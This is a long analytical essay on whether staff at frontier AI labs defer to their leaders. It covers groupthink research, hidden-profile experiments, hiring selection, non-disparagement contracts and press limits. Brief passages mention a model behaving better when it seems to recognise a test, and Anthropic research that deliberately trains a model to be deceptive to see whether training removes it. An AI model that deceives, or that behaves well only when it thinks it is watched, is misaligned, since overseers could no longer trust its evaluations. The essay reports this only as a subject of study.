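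In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), the psychologist Robert Baron argued that groups suppress dissent, become overconfident and look down on outsiders far more often than Janis supposed, even when most of Janis's conditions are absent. Baron proposed three conditions instead: members identify with the group, the group has a recognisable view on the matter, and members doubt their own ability to judge it. All three could easily hold for a junior employee listening to a famous researcher explain AI risk.

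Baron's argument makes groupthink more plausible at any given lab, but it also makes the symptoms less informative. If nearly all groups show them, including groups that decide well, then finding self-censorship at a lab is almost no evidence that its decisions are bad.

Research supports the link between pushy leaders and narrow discussion, and gives some support to the idea that groups do better with a methodical procedure. A study of 19 international crises also supports Janis's claim that careless decisions turn out worse, though Janis co-wrote it. Researchers have not confirmed that cohesion is the main cause of groupthink, or that the conditions together produce a distinct syndrome. Esser thought it too early to accept or discard the theory as a whole.

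### What only one person knows

Psychologists have firmer evidence about a problem they call a *hidden profile*. Each member of a group has some facts that everyone knows and some that nobody else does. The shared facts point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by putting the unshared ones together.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while his rivals each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but a different two of his eight good ones, so the group together had all eight. The students knew that other members might have information they lacked, but they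 had to discuss the candidates from memory.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion often made the students' choices worse. In one version of the experiment, 61% of students preferred candidate B before they talked, because their handouts left out most of his faults, and 75% preferred him afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that chose A had each happened to start with at least two members who favoured him.

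Widely known facts come up more often in group discussions partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person mentions any given fact she knows with probability 30%. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. In a group of twenty, the widely known fact is almost certain to come up, while the other still has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse.

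Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Lu and colleagues also compared how groups used facts that only one member had. The share of those facts that a group mentioned at all correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, a large effect. The share of discussion spent on them correlated at only 0.25, according to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Whether anyone mentions a fact seems to matter more than how long the group discusses it. These are correlations, however, and more capable groups may both share more and decide better.

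People can also fail because they learn each other's conclusions too early. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the others' preferences. Only 28% solved it when they saw those preferences first, even if one of them was for the right answer. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they exchanged preferences first. A safety review that opens with the head of safety's recommendation is more like a discussion that starts with preferences.

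None of this requires a close-knit group, and familiarity may even help people decide well together. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups clues to a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when some clues were known to only one member. Friends may find it easier to ask each other what they know, or to mention something that doesn't fit.

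The experimenters designed these tasks so that the widely known facts would mislead. In ordinary work those facts may usually favour the right choice, and nobody knows how often a decision at an AI lab has a hidden profile. Lab staff can also reread test reports, which the students could not do. But the experiments suggest another reason why an employee might never mention that a model behaved better when it seemed to recognise a test. The meeting could end before the subject came up, even if she was not afraid to speak and did not assume her boss had already allowed for it. The more a lab restricts who can see which results, the more facts it will have that only a few people know.

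### Janis's conditions at frontier labs

Some of Janis's conditions clearly exist at frontier labs, but the best-documented ones are not always those with the strongest support in research.

| Janis's condition | Support in research | What outsiders know about the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak | Staff share a mission, but they also quarrel |
| Isolation from outside opinion | Some, mainly from historical cases | Much of the evidence is secret, though staff can read their critics |
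| A leader who pushes a favourite option | Fairly consistent | Founders are powerful, but how they run meetings is mostly unknown |
| No methodical procedure | Some | Labs publish safety procedures, but outsiders rarely see how strictly staff follow them |
| Similar members | Some, from historical cases | Likely, because of who applies and who stays |
| Stress from an outside threat | Mixed | Companies compete and face launch deadlines |
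| Temporary loss of confidence | Little tested | No good evidence |

The labs' missions give staff a reason to value belonging. According to Esser, Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis argue that groupthink is best understood as a group's effort to keep a good opinion of itself. That would fit a company whose staff believe it is more responsible than its rivals, since admitting a serious safety problem would threaten that belief. This is a plausible guess about the labs, but nobody has tested it there.

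Loyalty to a leader can also hold a group together when its members don't especially like each other, as Bertram Raven found in President Nixon's circle during Watergate. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Loyalty to Altman may explain many of the signatures, but employees also had money at stake, because his removal had put a planned share sale in doubt.

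AI labs also face time pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date. A comparable case is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Esser and a colleague went through the official report on the accident and found twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as statements that didn't, and the proportion that fitted rose in the last day before the launch. But the investigators were explaining a disaster, so they had reason to dwell on what went wrong. McCauley and Tetlock's team each compared good and bad decisions, and neither found that time pressure predicted groupthink.

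People at the labs argue a lot, both in Amodei's own channel at Anthropic and over whether frontier development should continue at all. This is the clearest mismatch with Janis's theory, since a group that punished dissent as he described would have fewer such arguments. But the arguments are weaker evidence that the labs use all their information. The debate about Amodei's remark at a staff meeting concerned something everyone there had heard. A company could argue constantly about its leader's opinions and still never discuss a test result that only one engineer saw.

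Size matters as well, because Janis wrote about small groups who met and decided together. When Raven objected that the Watergate group was not cohesive, Janis replied that only five people made the real decisions. Frontier labs employ far too many people to be one group in this sense. Anthropic's seven founders, or a committee that approves a model's release, are closer to what Janis had in mind. But Shlegeris's complaint was about many of Anthropic's staff, most of whom have never sat in a meeting of either group.

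### Deference, correlated error or groupthink?

Some researchers use "groupthink" loosely. *Making better decisions in groups* describes the common theme of the term's many meanings as a loss of independence, which it traces either to members having similar knowledge or to their adapting to each other. By that standard, two engineers who have read the same evaluation show some degree of groupthink even if they have never met.

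"Groupthink" is such a broad term that it hides differences that matter to an outsider. An anonymous survey might reveal doubts that employees suppress for the sake of harmony, but it would probably miss a fact that only one engineer has or a flawed evaluation that misled everyone. Somebody would have to check the evaluation itself. Groups plainly fail in hidden-profile experiments, but even there groupthink is only one of several possible reasons. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) also lists lack of effort and fear of speaking.

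Shlegeris alleges that staff trust their leaders too much, not that they want to please each other, so "deference" is a more accurate name for the problem than "groupthink". "Correlated error" better describes the danger to outsiders, who may count many people's shared mistake as many separate judgements. "Groupthink" would be fair if records showed that a particular group, such as the founders or a release committee, had dismissed objections to preserve agreement, but no such records are public. A lab that cites its lively internal debates may well be right to deny groupthink, but its staff could still be trusting their leaders' judgement on the questions they don't debate.

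## What leads staff inside a lab to believe what their leaders believe?

Shlegeris thinks Anthropic employees trust their leaders partly because demanding jobs leave them little time to check what those leaders tell them. Other people who have worked at the labs, or argued with those who do, point to hiring, money, secrecy and employees' wish to think well of their work. There is also some evidence that staff share their leaders' beliefs less than outsiders suppose.

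### Too busy to check

Shlegeris thought most of Anthropic's staff trust the company too much, though he doubted that anyone can sensibly trust or distrust it as a whole, since executives, employees, board members and investors each influence different things it does. In one sense he gave, people are trustworthy if their statements make it easy to predict how they will act in many different situations, and he didn't think Anthropic met that standard. He thought it generally hard to take companies literally, and he judged Anthropic's leaders less committed to truthfulness than the rationalists, the community around LessWrong that prizes accurate belief. Another commenter replied that a company makes decisions, so people can reasonably ask whether it does what it says. Shlegeris's own complaint seems to depend on people being able to judge this.

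Shlegeris was more lenient about whether the trust does harm. Most safety-minded employees are busy with their own jobs and give little thought to questions such as what a state legislature should do about AI. Before an employee could usefully press her leaders about a bill, she would have to understand it, the alternatives and the company's reasons. Shlegeris thought this would take so long that most staff would do better to leave the judgement to someone with a smaller conflict of interest, who could do the work for everybody. If 200 employees each spent 100 hours on the bill, they would use about ten working years in total, while one analyst spending 100 hours on it would use less than three weeks.

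Shlegeris also thought it had sometimes been good that staff applied little pressure, because people in AI safety often have strong and rather arbitrary views about what a company must never do. His example was Anthropic's decision to push the capabilities frontier by building models more capable than any that existed. He thought this was probably good for the world and that resistance from staff would probably have made things worse. But he added that the leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting whether they would do it, so staff who believed them were misinformed.

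Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company significantly accelerated the AI race, in part by advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The example will persuade only people who share his view of the decision.

Anthropic's leaders are much less worried than Shlegeris is that AI systems will turn out to be severely misaligned, meaning that the systems pursue aims their developers never intended. If the evidence were ambiguous, he would expect the leaders to keep building more powerful models when he would not. He also worried that an employee who adopted their view of this risk could make the same mistake, even if they had told her exactly what they believed.

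A critic in the same thread thought Shlegeris was letting staff off too lightly. The critic argued that employees give a company much of its strength, so they must try to find out whether it is working towards something terrible. Staff already have a voice and much of the relevant context, the critic said, and should object if their leaders lobby against regulation. The critic accepted that this duty has limits and that some staff may already be fulfilling it. Shlegeris replied that people can sensibly accept some risk to their own judgement. At 23 he had agreed to work on a secret project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, knowing that secrecy could distort his thinking.

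Lack of time is a good reason not to campaign against a decision, but employees who haven't studied their company's position on a bill can still say that they haven't. TsviBT recommends this to anyone who defers to others' judgment.

### Joining, persuasion and pressure

A forum commenter considering how joining Anthropic might affect them gave three reasons a company's staff might share the same beliefs. Some people already agree with the company when they join, some change their minds after talking to colleagues, and some come under pressure, for example from their own wish to keep their income. The commenter expected a year at Anthropic to change their views mostly through discussion, which they considered broadly good, and thought their record of independence would protect them from pressure.

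Selection effects in hiring could be large. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical plan with a 10% chance of destroying the world and job candidates whose estimates of that chance vary at random. If only people who find the risk acceptable work at the company, they will all sincerely think it is low. Suppose 100 candidates have estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only those below 5% take the job. The company gets 25 employees whose average estimate is 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure. They formed their estimates independently and would give the same answers in an anonymous survey.

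Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in reply to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that this kind of selection is "very real" there. The company doesn't have to reject anyone for this to happen. Gao said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress.

But selection doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's staff agree with its leaders. Gao guessed that the vast majority of staff didn't take the risk of extinction from AGI seriously, although the heads of the labs had said publicly that it could happen. Another participant called this insane and asked whether a taboo kept staff from discussing it. The reply was that a taboo isn't needed to explain it, because leaders find it very hard to make employees believe anything specific. Most people care more about their pay, colleagues and families,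 just as the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion about delivery drones.

Coxon, who worked at both companies, drew a similar contrast, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Selection might explain both attitudes, if worried people who are willing to work at a lab tend to choose Anthropic.

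Outsiders should hope that lab staff are persuaded honestly, since an employee who changes her mind after seeing good evidence is reasoning well. But a critic pointed out to the commenter that colleagues also pass on beliefs they acquired for bad reasons. If an engineer's teammates believe something because it protects the value of their shares, they can talk her into it even if she owns none. The critic also warned that people often wrongly think they are special enough to resist groupthink. The critic added that lab staff increasingly hand over their thinking to AI models and may repeat a model's opinions as their own. An engineer who consults three colleagues might then hear the same model's opinion from all of them.

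People at the labs disagree about how much pressure comes from money. One Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his shares in the company barely affected him when he argued for steps that would cost it business. He thought he was biased in many other ways, by his social circle, his secure high-status job, his dislike of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Gao's impression was that many senior staff at OpenAI no longer work for the money and instead want to achieve something great or help shape the future. If so, much of the pressure would remain even if employees lost their shares.

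Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he left that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*).

To separate the three sources, an investigator would have to know what the same people believed at different times.

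| Main source of agreement | When staff join | While they work there | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | They already agree with the leaders | Their views change little | Their views change little |
| Honest persuasion | Some disagree | They change their minds after seeing particular evidence or arguments | They keep the new view and can give reasons for it |
| Money and status | Some disagree | Their views drift towards whatever suits the company, especially if they have a lot to lose | Their views drift back |

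Dated statements of what people believed before they joined would help most. Joe Carlsmith published one when he moved to Anthropic, writing that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought its staff and leaders typically were. If he becomes less worried, readers can compare his new reasons with his old ones. He sensibly declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since that would have meant promising not to learn from them.

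The dates on which shares vest, when employees come to own them, offer a rough test of the effect of money. If many people at a lab became more critical soon after vesting, money had probably been restraining what they said, and perhaps what they believed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. The chance of a payout from either company is therefore a poor explanation for his warning about both. His choice is much weaker evidence about the colleagues who stayed, some of whom may have disagreed with him.

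### How lab work shapes safety research

In the summer of 2026, Gao made a broader complaint. He wrote that safety researchers' thinking at the labs is "extremely distorted", and that people should consider this when deciding where to work. When others asked for examples, he gave six:

- Researchers have an incentive to work on capabilities, or on things that help capabilities or can go into a product.
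- When a method already works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might eventually fail.
- They treat it as good for the company to go faster and win. Gao thought Anthropic was especially bad in this respect.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. Gao thought LessWrong could use a little more of this habit, but that too much of it is also harmful.
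- They easily come to justify all their work by tiny improvements to something big, and neglect more ambitious projects.
- They overestimate the value of what people inside labs know and wrongly dismiss outside work as irrelevant.

Of these, only the wish for the company to win seems like a belief that staff take from their leaders. The others could develop even if the leaders never gave an opinion. In his earlier comment, Gao said that alignment projects at OpenAI get a huge boost if researchers can argue that they will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher who wants computing time will tend to propose such projects. After a few years, most of what she knows will be about making current models behave, and she may sincerely think this is most of the alignment problem.

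Commercial pressure on research has probably grown. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said that he had been relatively well insulated from it but that this is probably different now.

Another participant suggested that lab staff judge their released models against worse ones the public never sees. An employee could then correctly call a model the company's most aligned yet, even if it still misbehaved often enough to worry an outsider.

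Gao has seen OpenAI from the inside, so his account of it deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but he doesn't work at Anthropic, and his remark about that company is an outsider's judgement. He also proposed a way to observe some of the distortion. He wrote that the median person at a lab often underpredicts both capabilities progress and the appearance of scary alignment failures, and he didn't think this was a coincidence.

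Staff may underestimate alignment failures and capabilities for different reasons. A lab gains if its staff expect few alignment failures, because they will then object less to a release. It has no obvious reason to want them to underestimate its own products, and investors might prefer the opposite, so money alone doesn't explain low forecasts of capabilities well. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described one such underestimate when he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was happening "faster than we thought", as TheWrap reported.

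One reply to Gao was that many people outside the labs also mispredict capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, low forecasts of capabilities at a lab may not result from working there.

A fairer test would compare how people inside and outside the labs answer the same questions at the same time. Suppose each group predicts how many of ten listed alignment failures will appear in next year's models, and eight do. If the typical lab employee had predicted three and the typical outsider four, the labs could be blamed for only a small part of the employees' error. Even that part might come from who joins a lab rather than what happens to them there. If the typical outsider had predicted seven, Gao's case would look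 much stronger.

### What secrets do to the people who know them

One participant answered Gao by quoting Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg described what happens to an official who gains access to intelligence far more restricted than ordinary top-secret material.

The official soon forgets what it was like not to have this information, and thinks everyone without it is a fool. It takes her two or three years to learn that the secret reports leave a lot out, are often inaccurate and can mislead her as badly as a newspaper can. Until then, she finds it very hard to learn from anyone without a clearance. Whenever such a person advises her, she wonders whether they would say the same if they knew what she knows, which is so tiring that she eventually stops listening. She also has to hide what she knows,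 so she starts to treat these conversations as a way to manage what the other person believes.

Ellsberg had watched this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. He later urged Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger doubted that he could learn anything from them, because he thought his government made policy very differently. Ellsberg replied that the recent disaster in Cambodia hadn't looked so different. Kissinger also dismayed Ellsberg by objecting that certain people "didn't have clearances".

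Someone in the thread replied that the passage exactly matched their experience, adding that the vast majority of lab employees had unfortunately been at a lab for less than two or three years. Figures for Anthropic and OpenAI support the second point. An employee who left Anthropic after two years wrote in *Saying Goodbye*, under the name mellogood, that they had joined before 86.5% of its full-time staff. OpenAI's staff has roughly doubled every year, according to an employee's comment under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. At that rate, no more than a quarter of its staff can have been there for two years. If Ellsberg's timing applies to labs, most of their staff know the secrets but haven't yet learned that some of them are worth little.

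The comparison with government is imperfect, because lab employees can read their critics and outsiders can test any model that a company has released. An employee may also be right to ignore a critic who is guessing about results she has seen. But she may get used to ignoring outsiders and keep doing so on questions where her inside information is irrelevant. Unreleased test results can help her judge how a model behaves, but not whether a treaty on AI could work, and an outside expert on treaties may know far more about that.

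### The arguments staff do have

Staff at the labs often disagree with their leaders, some of them directly. The debate in Amodei's own channel, which Avasarala described, is the best-known example at Anthropic. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a quieter disagreement from 2023. Hubinger was planning to train a model to be deceptive, then see whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned him not to assume that the deception would survive. Hubinger agreed that it might not, but said that such a result might only mean they hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

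A reporter was present, so both men may have been on their best behaviour. Still, Kaplan asked Hubinger to keep two possibilities open, the opposite of what Janis feared from a leader with a favourite plan.

By September 2026, some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six people who spoke to The Irish Times. Gao had written earlier that people at OpenAI don't really get fired for caring about extinction, though he set aside one complicated case and said the few other incidents were hard to interpret. Fear of dismissal alone seems a poor explanation for what staff believe, but they may still feel pressure to keep quiet outside the company, including from contracts and media rules.

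Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried, according to TheWrap. If junior staff copied their leaders, the two groups would be about equally worried. The difference might arise because senior people have seen more evidence, or because less worried people leave before they are promoted. This was Marks's impression, not a survey result, but it fits Gao's guess that most people at OpenAI didn't share their leaders' stated fears.

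Leaders may also adopt beliefs from their staff. In the same week that employees were discussing Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, as The Irish Times reported. The timing doesn't prove that employees changed either man's mind, since both had warned about AI's dangers before. But an outsider who later found staff and leaders in agreement couldn't safely assume that the staff had deferred to the leaders.

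### What Zarkesh noticed after he left

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and addressed his letter to his former colleagues. He describes a belief that Anthropic's rivals are too irresponsible to lead, which open argument inside the company had apparently done little to change. He thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he doesn't accuse his former colleagues of greed.

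His argument starts from the company's founding idea, that the world is better off if people who understand AI's dangers are among those who build it. Anyone who accepts this has an unselfish reason to keep Anthropic ahead of its rivals. Relaxing a safety rule that might slow the company down can also seem unselfish. But this reasoning works only if the rivals would behave worse. Anthropic's staff therefore have an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, because the better they think of it, the harder it is to justify their own speed. Zarkesh argues that the company's strategy changed as this reasoning would suggest. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to want progress towards recursive self-improvement.

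The incentive is also personal. Someone who thinks of herself as an altruist will find it very painful to consider that her work might be making the world worse, as Zarkesh himself did. He adds that a bias is particularly hard to see when intelligent and well-meaning colleagues share it. He was already questioning the company's effect on the world before he resigned, but he didn't recognise the extent of his own *motivated reasoning* (reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach) until he had left.

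A Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, adds that Zarkesh had called the culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. But he hadn't realised then that distrust of other companies might be turning some of the industry's most important partners into enemies, and he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. So an employee who notices that his colleagues all think alike may still not notice which of his own beliefs he picked up from them.

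Zarkesh changed his mind after leaving, as one would expect if pressure had shaped his views, though the pressure he describes comes more from conscience than from money. Other explanations also fit. In the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, any of whom could have persuaded him with good or bad arguments. Someone who has just resigned also has a motive to conclude that leaving was right.

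The facts also changed when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs normally keep confidential. Zarkesh saw this as an act of good faith, but acknowledged that OpenAI might also expect to benefit from rules based on that measure.

A belief can be true even if people have a motive for holding it. OpenAI might really be less careful than Anthropic, even if staff find it comforting to think so. Anthropic also hasn't always prioritized keeping its lead. Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

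A short survey could test his explanation by asking employees of every lab which company they would most trust to lead. If most of the staff at each lab named their own, at least some of them would have to be wrong. A participant in the discussion of *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* thought that many people at many labs do believe something like this about their own lab, and found it worrying. That was an impression too, but the survey could check it.

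### Decent people in a reckless company

The post starts with a company that cares only about its finances. For that company, bankruptcy and the end of the world would be equally bad, because either would reduce its value to zero. If it had to choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share, it should take the gamble on financial grounds. Its employees presumably wouldn't want to, so the post's question is how the company could end up doing it anyway.

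Besides hiring people who underestimate the risk, the company could take advantage of employees acting separately. Suppose a hundred engineers all oppose a release, and the company replaces anyone who refuses to work on it. Each engineer can see that if she alone refuses, she will lose her job and the release will go ahead. Together they could stop it, but only if enough of them trusted the others to refuse too. An engineer may then start telling herself that the release is acceptable, since she is going to work on it anyway.

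The company could also have a hidden profile if three teams that rarely talk each know one of three facts that together reveal the danger. All of this could result from ordinary ways of running a large business, without anyone planning it.

Gao confirmed that people at OpenAI justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't, but he doubted that deliberate secrecy between teams explained much, at least at the time. He wrote that teams in a big company stop talking to each other by default, and that even when they do talk, senior people often have to put in a lot of work before anyone changes course. This makes an honest mistake more likely to survive, even if nobody tries to hide it.

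*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* presents these mechanisms as possibilities and leaves open whether the overall effect inside real labs is towards responsible behaviour. It also acknowledges that a company that replaces a dissenter loses time and probably gets someone less skilled. One engineer's refusal can therefore matter a little, especially if she is hard to replace.

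Another participant thought the post had neglected an equally important case, in which employees support a risky decision because they believe worse people would gain more power if their company went bankrupt. This is close to what Zarkesh describes at Anthropic. Staff who reason this way sincerely support the release, so a secret vote wouldn't stop it. They would have to find out whether the other companies are as bad as they think, which they can't learn from their kindness to each other or their leaders' good intentions.

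## Why do insiders who disagree stay quiet in public?

Some insiders doubt their lab's decisions but say so only to colleagues. The best-documented reason they stay quiet in public is contracts that restrict what they can say, although the most notorious of these bound people who were leaving.

### Promises not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Staff received much of their pay as units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. Those who didn't sign within sixty days of leaving would lose even their vested units, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the annual events where they could sell their units, so even those who signed had reason to worry that one critical remark would leave them unable to sell.

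Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He said this put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much to be able to criticise a former employer. When others left quietly, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed the agreement.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, released most of them from the promise, and said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers.

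OpenAI was less clear about share sales. US senators asked the company about rules that let former employees keep their equity but barred them from the sales. Stein-Perlman, in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, complained that OpenAI's reply ignored all the important questions and boasted about loosely related safety work instead.

That summer, someone on LessWrong claimed to know from private sources that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise. Several current and former employees replied that they had no such agreement, one after rereading his contract. But another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's current staff wouldn't have known about their company's terms either, because they would first see them when they left. Anyone who had signed a secret agreement also couldn't say so in the thread. The denials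 were therefore almost no evidence about employees who hadn't replied.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and was now removing them. He also said that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

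Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused to sign would miss out on extra money, not lose something she had already earned. One commenter said a company that dismisses someone for good reason might fairly pay that person not to complain about the dismissal. But the commenter thought a much narrower agreement would be enough, one that could let the person reveal having signed it and criticise whatever the company did later.

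Both companies have now publicly disowned the practice. Outsiders mostly learn what departing staff sign from the staff themselves, so they could easily miss a new secret clause.

Exit agreements can't explain much of the silence among current employees, who haven't signed them yet. A participant in *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another thought that only one or two safety staff had left any leading lab in protest. Both could be right, since someone who leaves for a different job can still criticise their old employer. But if those six had held the same views for months before leaving, something other than an exit agreement had kept them quiet.

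### Permission to talk to the press

A LessWrong post urged safety researchers at labs who would prefer an international ban on AGI to say so publicly. It also urged outsiders to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who joined a lab and didn't speak out. In the comments, in 2025, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this silence with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book calling for a halt to the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

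Nanda thinks large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them to avoid remarks that could become an embarrassing headline. He says press offices often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts agree because they want to interview other employees later. He doesn't think an employee would be fired for calling the race insane, but he thinks the company would probably stop approving that person's interviews. Someone who repeatedly gave interviews against instructions might be fired.

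Nanda also thought speaking out was a poor use of a researcher's influence. A public remark may go unnoticed and change nothing, or it may annoy people inside the lab whose help the researcher needs. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, which he thought had already happened to some extent. He expected a widely shared internal memo to do more good.

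Nanda also had a simpler reason, which was that he disagreed with the post. He thought a ban had almost no chance politically, and that alignment wasn't so hard that every less drastic plan must fail. He asked readers to consider that he might honestly disagree before concluding that his job had corrupted him.

Soares answered that policymakers look to the labs to find out whether the danger is real. They often hear that AI carries risks, but hardly ever hear a lab employee ask the world to stop everyone, including their own company. He said several elected officials had remarked on this to him. He thought researchers could do a lot by mentioning in interviews about technical work that they wished the world would stop. If a lab withdrew press permission over such a remark, he thought the researcher should challenge the decision and, if the lab wouldn't back down, probably leave and say why.

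Nanda's account of press permission supports Soares's complaint more than it answers it. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom would welcome a halt, and the press office allows ten to give interviews because it trusts them not to call for one. A senator who listens to all ten will hear nobody call for a halt and may conclude that hardly anyone at the lab wants one. Nanda conceded that listeners could draw wrong conclusions from his podcast interview. He thought people should always assume that a company's employee isn't speaking completely freely. But a senator who follows this advice will also have to discount sincere reassurance from employees.

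Nanda's argument about disagreement was stronger. Another participant agreed with him, and feared that calling for a pause too early would use up political support that would be more useful later, when there was better evidence of misalignment. Someone working on capabilities at OpenAI opposed a pause but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. An outsider who took everyone's silence as hidden support for a ban would have misread all of these people. But the post was addressing researchers who privately do want a ban, and other people's disagreement doesn't excuse their silence.

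Nanda and Soares also disagreed about how much a few people could achieve by speaking out. Nanda said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees would publicly ask for everyone to be stopped, and he doubted that a handful of researchers would matter when famous scientists had already said the same thing. He expected that even if half of the safety staff spoke up, the others would contradict them, and policymakers would see only a mess of disagreement. Soares thought that as few as 12 respected people at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues to express the view. He also thought policymakers would be better informed if they saw the disagreement than if they saw a false calm.

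In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is far more than 50, but the petition didn't ask for a ban, so Nanda may have been right about that stronger demand. Signing wasn't dissent at Anthropic, because Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan backed the same call, as City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported. The petition shows that many employees will express concern when their leaders do too, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would contradict them.

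### Employees who spoke bluntly

Several lab employees replied with roughly the statements the post requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone seems really bad, and that he wished the world could coordinate not to. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities called humanity's approach to AI incredibly reckless. The employee was about 70% confident that a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the present course, and said that voicing such views inside Anthropic carried little social penalty, though the penalty might be greater at other labs.

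Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further in September 2026, when he supported Jacob Coxon's public warning. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

These cases show that some people can be blunt, but they can't show that it is safe for everyone, since employees who are afraid to speak don't appear in the thread. Hubinger and Gao were also well known, so a lab that punished them would have attracted a lot of attention. A new engineer unknown outside the lab lacks that protection.

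It is also hard to say what counts as speaking out. Nanda pointed out that someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time could agree with every word of Gao's statement. So could someone who thinks a deal is impossible and the labs should keep racing. Other readers took the statement as a clear objection to the race. An employee may choose wording vague enough for colleagues to accept, and outsiders then learn little from it.

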